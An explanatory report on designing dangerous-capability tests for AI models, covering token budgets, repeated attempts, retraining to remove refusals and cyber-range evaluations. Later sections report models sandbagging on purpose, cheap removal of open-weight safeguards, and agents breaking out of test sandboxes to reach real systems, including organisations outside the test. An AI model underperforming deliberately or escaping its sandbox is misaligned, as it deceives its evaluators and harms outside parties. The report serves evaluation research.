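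The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that took over a simulated company network with strong security controls. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, so extra attempts can't improve on these results. But nobody was responding to alerts, and the institute cautions that a real attacker would have to avoid or outpace detection. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which would give defenders a long time to notice it.

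The same formula can also understate the danger. It treats attempts as independent, but a person can learn from four failed attempts and improve the fifth. Many criminals also don't care which company they rob, and a failure that alerts one company doesn't usually warn the next. A gang that spreads its attempts over several similar targets may therefore have close to the full pass@k chance of succeeding at least once.

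### One long attempt or ten short ones

An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can spend them all on one long attempt or divide them among several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten at the same total budget. At the largest budgets, dividing the tokens raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 0.50 to 0.78 on HealthBench. On benchmarks where the model works in a computer environment, the gains were 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the top of the budget range. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total budget somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens.

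If the token budget is too small, splitting it across ten attempts leaves each one too short to succeed. No model the institute tested completed The Last Ones, a long attack, with less than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed, and pass@10 would have been zero. A single attempt of 100 million tokens could have succeeded.

In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept producing better solutions as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the improvement slowed. Beyond a certain budget, which varied by benchmark, extending a run had no lasting advantage over starting a new one. A thorough evaluation of what a well-funded attacker could do therefore needs several long attempts.

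### Human time as a guide to the budget

Before running a test, evaluators need some idea of how many tokens would be enough. The institute tried to estimate this from the time a skilled person needs for the same task. It plotted human time against the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each task, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges. The number of tokens rose with human time, following a power law. Roughly, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for a week's work.

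The institute gives the exponent of this power law as roughly 0.7 to 1.0. The round figures fit better if this exponent describes how human time grows with tokens. If it described how tokens grow with human time, an hour-long task would need only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, whereas the round figures imply a thousandfold increase. *Think Fast* (2026) also supports the first reading. It measures the difficulty of questions both in human time and in the reasoning tokens a model needs, and finds that ten times the human time corresponds to about fifteen times the tokens.

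A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The institute estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and every run that completed it used more than 2.5 million tokens. A limit of 50 million tokens revealed a lot of capability in March, but it would now be too low for some tests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Stopping those runs at 50 million would have turned at least six of the 12 successes into failures.

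For any single task, though, human time is a poor predictor. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared experts' difficulty ratings for 500 programming tasks with the tokens that agents used. The rank correlation was only 0.32, and 11.1% of the tasks rated at more than an hour needed fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems.

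These findings conflict less than they seem to. The institute's tasks range from very short to many hours, and a trend over such a range can be strong even if it is useless for distinguishing a ten-minute task from a half-hour one. The institute also counted only the tokens in the successful run that used the fewest, while the programming study counted the tokens agents typically used, including wasted ones. Evaluators can use human time to estimate whether a task needs a million tokens or a hundred million, but not whether it needs 30 million or 50 million. The institute has tested the relation between human time and tokens only in programming and hacking.

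### Comparing older and newer models

Two models can get the same low score under a tight token limit for different reasons. An older model may have been stuck, so more tokens would have changed little, while a newer one may still have been making progress when the test ended. On the hacking challenges, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer a model was, the more it gained from each tenfold increase in tokens, almost without exception. They found hardly any such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

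The newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. They also needed fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks that the researchers analysed in this way, but those savings were less regular. Scores under a tight token limit would have reflected the savings but missed much of the improvement in difficulty and consistency.

The token budget has a large effect on estimates of progress. The institute measures the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it estimates about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. The length doubles every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks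 systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, since in May the longest task in the set took 12 hours.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two reasons why the institute kept the lower limit. A constant 2.5 million tokens makes results comparable over the years, and without the limit the best models succeed so often that their time horizons become impossible to calculate. By then the limit no longer solved the second problem, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time even with 2.5 million tokens. Tests with the low limit also measure how much better models have become at using a small token budget, whereas a release decision depends on what an attacker could do with a large one.

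Repeated attempts distort comparisons in the opposite direction. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from dividing their token budget among ten attempts, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Reporting pass@10 from short runs therefore makes the generations look closer together than reporting a single long run with the same total number of tokens.

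### What large budgets cost

A single long run isn't very expensive. In March, the institute paid about $10 on average for a run limited to 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 for one model. Harder tests cost more. Zero Energy runs cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. With GPT-6 Astra, they cost a median of $429 and took a median of 42.6 hours. If a developer wants results before a release, the time may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

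The returns on extra tokens also shrink. The institute found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 30% to 60% takes six doublings, or 64 times as many tokens.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce four, and ten at $10 produce five. The cost per success is $20, then $12.50, then $20. It falls at first because very short attempts nearly always fail, then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that still fail. The institute suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is sensible for estimating whether an attack would be profitable, but in this example it would mean reporting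 a success rate of 40% when the model can reach 50%. An extra $7.50 per success would be unlikely to deter an attacker who expects to steal something valuable.

Evaluators can save money by running fewer trials where the result is already clear. The institute's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public question sets, the software cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores, but the savings may not carry over to long cyberattacks. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare, because a single success may be what the evaluators are looking for. The software therefore calls for more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

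### Reporting a curve

Evaluators can plot success against budget without running extra trials. If they run every trial up to the highest limit and record when each one succeeds, they already have the result for every lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* does this by replaying finished runs with a smaller budget. Replaying can't show results above the original limit, and a model told it had fewer tokens might have worked differently. One DeepSeek model in that study showed almost no gain from a larger budget, but its runs had stopped at such a low limit that there was little to replay.

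McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the curve together with the rules on resubmission, feedback and repeated attempts. Of 61 sources they examined for these benchmarks, 42 did not give a token limit and 34 did not give the number of attempts per task. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a minimum informative budget, at which a model has stopped solving new tasks.

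A curve that plots scores against tokens can still mislead, because token prices vary so much between models. The Decoder reports that a cyber test of 100 million tokens cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. METR (2026) therefore treats a score as a function of expenditure, which can be money, time or tokens. If the horizontal axis is money, the attacker's budget in the threat model determines where to read the curve. The ransom gang in the earlier example could spend $10,000 on one attempt, enough for about 117 runs of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A test that stops after one such run uses about 1% of that budget with Opus 4.6 and far less with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

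## Allowing for changes to the model itself

A larger token budget lets a model make fuller use of its existing abilities. An attacker may also be able to change those abilities by training the model further. Evaluators therefore have to decide which version of a model to test: the one the developer releases, one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, or one trained for the dangerous task.

Whether an evaluation allows changes to the model can decide its result. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, it scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the score didn't show what it knew. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI then trained a version to comply and to do better at biology.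 This version scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

C(m | T, E, B), as defined earlier, holds the model m fixed. If an attacker has a training budget R, evaluators need the highest value of C(m′ | T, E, B) over every model m′ that the attacker could make from m within R. This maximum can't be lower than C(m | T, E, B), because the attacker can leave the model unchanged. A single round of training may produce a model that is less capable than the original, so testing that model gives evaluators another lower bound on the maximum.

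### Testing without refusals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tells evaluators to estimate the full capability that the attacker in the threat model could extract. They should test a version of the AI model with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, even if they have to make one specially, and use the highest settings and the best scaffolds available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on that capability.

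*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats closed models differently. People can reach these models only through the developer's own service, and the framework allows evaluators to test them as deployed, with refusals and monitoring in place. The results reflect the product's current risk only while the refusals hold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends testing both with and without safeguards, which can show whether a model looks safe because it is weak or because its safeguards are holding.

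It is hard to make a version of a model that never refuses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined several "helpful-only" models, which developers or hobbyists have trained to comply with every request. The helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful prompts. Other models complied but expressed regret when asked afterwards, which suggests that the training had only a shallow effect. An evaluator who assumes that a helpful-only model always tries will count some of its refusals as inability, so evaluators need to measure the refusal rate on the dangerous-capability test itself.

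### Five ways to improve an agent

Removing refusals uncovers abilities that a model already has. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues instead measured how much an attacker could add to an agent's abilities. They gave the attacker 8 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could improve the agent in five ways.

| Method | What the attacker does | What it cost in the experiments | Possible if the first failure is final? |
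|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Runs the agent again from the start | Up to 33 attempts in 8 hours | No |
| More turns | Lets each attempt run for longer | 2.5 hours to reach 40 turns, after which the gains stopped | Yes |
| Revised prompts | Has the model study its last failure and add advice to the next prompt | Up to 15 rounds in 8 hours | No |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks | 7.1 hours | Yes, in advance |
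| Revised workflow | Has the model redesign how the agent plans and uses its tools | About 2 hours per redesign, plus a final test | Yes, in advance |

Self-training is the only method that changes the weights. An attacker can try the other four on a closed model too, as long as the developer allows enough queries.

The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model now several generations old. The researchers used three collections of hacking challenges: InterCode CTF, from a competition for high school students, and the harder NYU CTF and Cybench. They removed 10 unsolvable tasks from InterCode, kept 54 for practice and tested on the remaining 36.

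With 20 turns and one attempt, the agent solved 58% of the InterCode test tasks. Revising the prompt was the best method within the 8-hour budget, and it raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to a little over 81%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from trying again, though. After ten rounds, the agent had left an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved with revised prompts and 7.3 with plain repetition.

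Self-training also helped, even though the model had only 33 of its own successes to learn from. The retrained model did better than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts. Longer training made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of further attempts.

Results improved much less on the harder Cybench challenges. Going from 10 turns to 30 cut the average number of failed tasks per run from 18.7 to 15.1 out of 36 on InterCode, but only from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40 on Cybench. The experiments are good evidence that a fixed test can miss cheap improvements, but they do little to show that spending $36 would turn a poor hacking agent into a dangerous one.

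Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei describes the possible improvements as a bubble around the model and suggests that the bubble's size may be a better guide than a single score to which harms a developer could have foreseen.

### Targets that can be reset and targets that remember

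The last column of the table reflects the earlier point that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker against some targets and serious ones against others. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can restore it to its starting condition or has many identical copies. A stateful environment, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, keeps the effects of earlier actions.

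An attacker can use repeated attempts and revised prompts only against a target that can be reset. Wei and colleagues assume the attacker gets only one attempt against a target that remembers earlier ones. More turns may still help, although the agent can't undo a bad step. Beyond that, the attacker has to prepare, for instance by gathering information about the target and building a copy to practise on.

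An attacker who uses part of the 8-hour budget for self-training has enough left for at most three attempts at the test tasks, compared with 33 without it. But the attacker only has to train the model once and can use the improved version on every later target. A gang planning to attack hundreds of companies would therefore have more reason to train than an 8-hour budget suggests.

The researchers used the same challenges for both cases and represented a stateful target by measuring only the success rate of a single attempt. They didn't build a target that locks accounts or raises alarms. An evaluator can still use the distinction to decide which score to report. For finding flaws in downloaded software, a score after many attempts with revised prompts is reasonable. For breaking into a live network, a better test would be to prepare the agent on a practice copy and then measure a single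 attempt on a fresh one.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI assumed a much richer attacker when it tested gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined a group with technical expertise, specialised training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The group could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train it considerably further. To simulate this attacker, the researchers applied OpenAI's best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

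They trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They trained further versions for biology, with a web browser, and for hacking, with a command line and a browser. They compared these versions with three open-weight models already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below its High threshold, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

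In biology, the training substantially improved many scores, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. The model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

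In hacking, the training made almost no difference. Scores on the professional-level challenges rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance, and every version scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of weak general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these.

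This helps explain why Wei and colleagues apparently gained more by spending $36 than OpenAI did with a far more elaborate effort. Most of their gain came from repeated attempts at easy challenges. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They consider that feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but think it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

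OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology with existing open-weight models. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

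The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain its rivals. This bias strengthens their conclusion that the added risk is small. Their conclusion about the High threshold is less secure, because they list several reasons why they may have missed the model's maximum capability, including small training sets, simple scaffolds and the lack of any examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add a little and together bring open-weight models up to a dangerous level.

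### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that no other developer of a leading open-weight model had followed OpenAI in reporting such tests before release. There is also no standard procedure for the tests. Training can vary in data, length and method, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of change may fail against another, but testing every combination would cost too much.

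Safeguards in open-weight models remain easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* puts the cost for Kimi K2.5, a much newer model, at a few hundred dollars. Attackers often don't have to do this work themselves. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, tested open-weight models that others had already modified to remove refusals and found almost no guardrails left.

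Removing knowledge from a model may be a more durable safeguard than teaching it to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such a model could still answer questions when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Testers who retrain a model but don't give it web access could therefore miss part of the danger.

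In July 2026 the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with closed American models, which the evaluators ran with their safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5 on average. It could not exploit any of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser to run an attacker's code, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average.

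The assessment reports no further training of Kimi K3. Outsiders don't have the closed models' weights, so testing those models without safeguards fairly approximates what most attackers could reach. For Kimi K3, the same kind of test leaves out the further training that anyone with enough computing power could do after the release. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best models was wide, and OpenAI's experience suggests that extra training may add little to a model's hacking skill, but the results for gpt-oss can't establish how large the effect would be for Kimi K3.

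*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* proposes allowing for such changes by setting a lower threshold for open-weight models and judging them by what a well-resourced group could extract through training. If a closed model counts as dangerous at a 50% success rate, an open-weight model might count as dangerous at 35%. Using a margin takes much less work than retraining every model. But choosing its size requires knowing roughly how much training adds, which can vary by field. Training improved gpt-oss a great deal in biology and almost not at all in hacking.

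### Whether every model should face this test

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wants developers to train and test specialised versions of all their leading models. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that companies otherwise underestimate the risk. He found that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and he found limited evidence that it was running them. In reply, a commenter who had helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022 recalled warning colleagues that it would be "worse than useless" if it never included such training.

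OpenAI then narrowed its commitment. Fortune (2025) reported Adler's complaint that the updated framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on selected examples. OpenAI now matches its testing effort to the access that attackers are likely to have, and cites releasing a model's weights as a case that calls for fine-tuning. The rule may change again, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

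The argument for OpenAI's narrower rule is that retraining is expensive and often irrelevant. A worst-case test needs experts to assemble the data and specialists to run the training, and it may delay a release. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a criminal who can only send prompts will never have the retrained model.

This argument depends on the weights staying with the developer. A thief who copies them can do everything that a user of an open-weight model can. The developer can't withdraw the stolen copy, and may not learn of the theft in time to run the missing test. Outsiders can also sometimes train a closed model without stealing its weights, because some developers sell a service that fine-tunes the model on a customer's examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through such a service. OpenAI's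 framework treats introducing one as a change that may require a new assessment.

Cost is a stronger objection to OpenAI's full procedure than to a modest one. Wei and colleagues' self-training cost about $32 in computing at their prices. Training the largest models would cost far more, but a short round would still be cheap compared with building them. It seems reasonable to expect the full procedure before a developer publishes a model's weights, or when the developer's security would not keep out the attackers in its threat model. For a well-guarded model, a short round would show whether training changes its scores at all, and would also help with a separate problem that arises even if no attacker gets the weights.

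### When a model fails on purpose

A model might do badly in a test because it is hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals doesn't rule this out, and may make it worse. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, models did simple arithmetic after learning that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been given. The helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose much more often than the ordinary version.

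*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly when it read transcripts, varied prompts and examined the models' internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

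Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. A single correct demonstration of the test task brought every sandbagging model back to its full score. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters a lot to a developer who wants to know if it can trust the model. It matters less for a capability evaluation, because the higher score is the better lower bound whether the model had been sandbagging or had just misunderstood the format.

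Two other kinds of training failed to restore the models' performance: training them to stop refusing, and training them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that start sandbagging on their own. Both of their sandbagging models came from one Llama model, and the tests had clear right answers, which a long cyberattack doesn't have. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models trained to resist this sort of training did so on biology and AI research tasks, although monitoring could detect them.

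Under OpenAI's framework, if a model is able and inclined to sandbag, evaluators should find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Both are difficult for the most capable models. The demonstrations in Taylor and colleagues' experiment came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A developer testing the strongest existing model would have to get demonstrations from human experts, who may not be able to demonstrate the hardest tasks.

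## The test environment: targets, defenders and isolation

Further training can give a model the skill to break into a server, but a test can reveal that skill only if it includes a server to break into. Similarly, a stolen password works only if the evaluators have created an account that accepts it, and a deceptive email achieves nothing unless a person, or a program simulating one, reads it and responds.

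Two agents with the same command line can have very different action spaces if their environments differ. Evaluators set the environment, E in C(m | T, E, B), by deciding which machines exist, what flaws they have, which of them can connect to one another, and whether anyone reacts to suspicious activity. They also decide how to detect success. Usually they plant something for the agent to find or change and write software that checks whether it did.

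### Puzzles, scenarios and cyber ranges

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, named after competitions in which people solve the same kind of puzzle. Evaluators hide a string of characters, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or server, and the model submits the string to prove that it exploited the weakness. Scoring only requires comparing two strings, so evaluators can run hundreds of these tests with little effort. But each test mostly measures a single skill, and the model starts with the information that a weakness exists and roughly where to look.

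A scripted scenario requires several skills in sequence. In some scenarios from CyScenarioBench, which Irregular builds from real incidents, the model has to find login details in a recording of a simulated meeting. Irregular also records how a run goes wrong, for example when the model chooses the wrong branch, pursues a dead end, or attempts a step that the network's state makes impossible. It says its measurements of how errors build up over a long run are still coarse.

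A cyber range is a simulated network. The AI Security Institute describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and flaws that experts arrange into a chain of attack steps. The attacker starts with access to the network, so these ranges don't test breaking in from outside.

| | Puzzle | Scripted scenario | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One program or server | A planned sequence of steps, sometimes with branches | A network of connected machines |
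| What success shows | A particular skill | The ability to combine skills along a planned route | The ability to find a way through a network and keep going |
| What is usually missing | Choosing a target and linking the steps | Routes that the designers did not think of | Defenders, and employees to deceive |
| Practical difficulty | Solutions may be online | Experts have to write each one and keep it private | Few exist, so results rest on little data |

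The categories overlap, since Irregular's largest scenarios take place in simulated networks and the institute's ranges follow a planned chain of steps. In May 2026 the institute had only two ranges, too few to include in its estimates of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced but withheld from the public, on puzzles and ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level puzzles. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

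The main range was The Last Ones, in which the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones. The attack includes exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how an unfamiliar program functions. Agents ran in a simple loop and had Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security-testing programs, and some additional hacking tools. The evaluators explicitly directed Mythos Preview to attack, gave it network access and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

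Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A lower success rate on the range than on the puzzles is to be expected, because small chances of failure add up over a long sequence. If a model got each step right 96% of the time and could not retry, it would complete all 32 steps only about 27% of the time.

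Unlike a well-run company's network, this one had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off a security alert. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview, once given access, could on its own attack at least small, weakly defended company networks. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

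The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which concerns the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Any environment in which each step depends on the last has this weakness. Evaluators can reduce it by starting some trials further along the chain, as in the earlier example, where the ransom gang's agent begins with an employee's password.

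In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, and with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had done it before.

The institute warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that the best models would all score about the same. Later in the year, even the better-protected Zero Energy range did not stop GPT-6.2 Astra in any run.

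### Adding decoys and defenders

In June 2026, Liu, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a benchmark designed to include more of what an attacker meets in a real network. One part contains 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, including 18 that were not publicly known. The other part has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. The agent receives only the address of an entry point and has to take over as much of the network as it can.

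Of the 156 machines, 43 lie on a route the designers planned, and the other 113 are decoys that lead nowhere. Some networks also contain honeypots, which are traps that look like useful targets and record anyone who accesses them. Others have anti-virus software, or machines that restart periodically and cut off an attacker who has not set up a way back in. In selected networks, an AI agent defends the network by reacting to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins or conspicuous scanning.

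GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, performed best of the six systems tested. Averaged over three attempts, it exploited 16.1% of the web flaws and scored 31.7% on the networks. These figures rise to 28.2% and 43.9% if a target counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on the networks with 15.0%, after the researchers excluded 12 trials in which it refused to continue. The network score includes credit for individual machines, so 31.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 completely took over that share of the networks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released considerably stronger models.

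Decoys can use up much of the agent's 500-step limit. One network has 5 machines on the planned route and 16 decoys, so an agent that spent 20 steps on each decoy would use 320 steps. Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would first work out which machines were likely to be useful.

Agents had trouble with more than finding the right machine. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about specific flaws and other weaknesses, its network score rose only to 46.3%. A map of the network without those details helped several agents only a little. In one failed task, agents took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords that led to the next machine. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised hacking agent, failed the same task.

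The defences had mixed effects. When anti-virus software removed an agent's malicious code, the agent could alter the code and quickly regain access. But agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. A honeypot could end an attack on a real company, but if nobody reads the warnings, it only wastes some of the agent's steps.

These results don't show how much the defences lowered the score, because the agents also faced decoys and a two-hour limit. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. In networks of 2 to about 30 machines, AI attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% when the network did not respond to them, and 0% to 55% after the researchers added AI defenders. These ranges don't show how far the success rate fell in each network, but the highest rate fell from 100% to 55%.

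A score against an AI defender depends on the defender's skill as well as the attacker's. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that its defenders made some of the same security mistakes as human defenders, and that the quality of monitoring was critical to the outcome. If evaluators replace the defender with a better model, the same attacker's score may fall. Evaluators therefore need to report which model defended the network and what it could monitor, and to use the same version of the defender when comparing attackers over time.

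### Unrealistic tests can be too easy or too hard

An attack is easier without defenders, and also when the attacker knows that a solution exists. An agent in a test can keep searching because it knows the evaluators planted something to find, whereas a criminal may spend a week on a program that has no exploitable flaw.

Other simplifications make the attack harder. AgentCyberRange leaves out phishing and other ways of deceiving people, so an agent that can't find a technical flaw can't trick an employee instead. It also leaves out attacks through suppliers and badly configured cloud accounts. Its two-hour limit is short compared with the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed for Zero Energy. A simulated network may also contain far fewer mistakes than a large company's network, where they accumulate over years as people add software and forget old accounts.

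Blocking internet access can also make a test too hard. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the American centre CAISI, reports that agents in the centre's evaluations used the internet mostly to install software. In hacking challenges they also read documentation and used a public database of factorised numbers to break codes. A human attacker would have all of these, so an agent may fail an offline test only because it couldn't read a manual. With unrestricted access, though, the agent may find the answer online. CAISI decided to run its programming tests offline and to let agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

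Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by using a copy of a real system. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used leading models to look for mistakes in a staging version of the institute's own research platform (a copy for trying out changes). They found several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted these mistakes, so the exercise was more realistic than a puzzle. But the staff worked alongside the models, so the result doesn't show what a model would have found alone.

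### When isolation fails

Evaluators usually run an agent in a sandbox, a set of computers isolated from everything else. The sandbox protects other people's systems from the agent and limits the agent to the actions the evaluators meant to allow. If the agent can reach something outside the sandbox, the test partly measures what it can do with resources that nobody listed.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes an early example. A version of o1-preview without the additional safety training was attempting a puzzle in which it had to exploit a flaw in a program on another computer. A bug had kept that computer from starting, so the puzzle couldn't be solved as intended. While looking for the computer, the model found that it could reach the software that managed the test machines, which someone had left open by mistake. It tried to repair the broken computer, failed, and then started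 a new copy that revealed the flag, the secret text it had to find. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and said its other security barriers had held, but noted that the model had pursued its goal by acquiring resources nobody meant it to have.

The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems during a test that the institute had accidentally made unsolvable. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but the institute thinks it could have worked against less secure systems.

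METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents left their test environment and together hacked Hugging Face over several days. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure by checking 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment.

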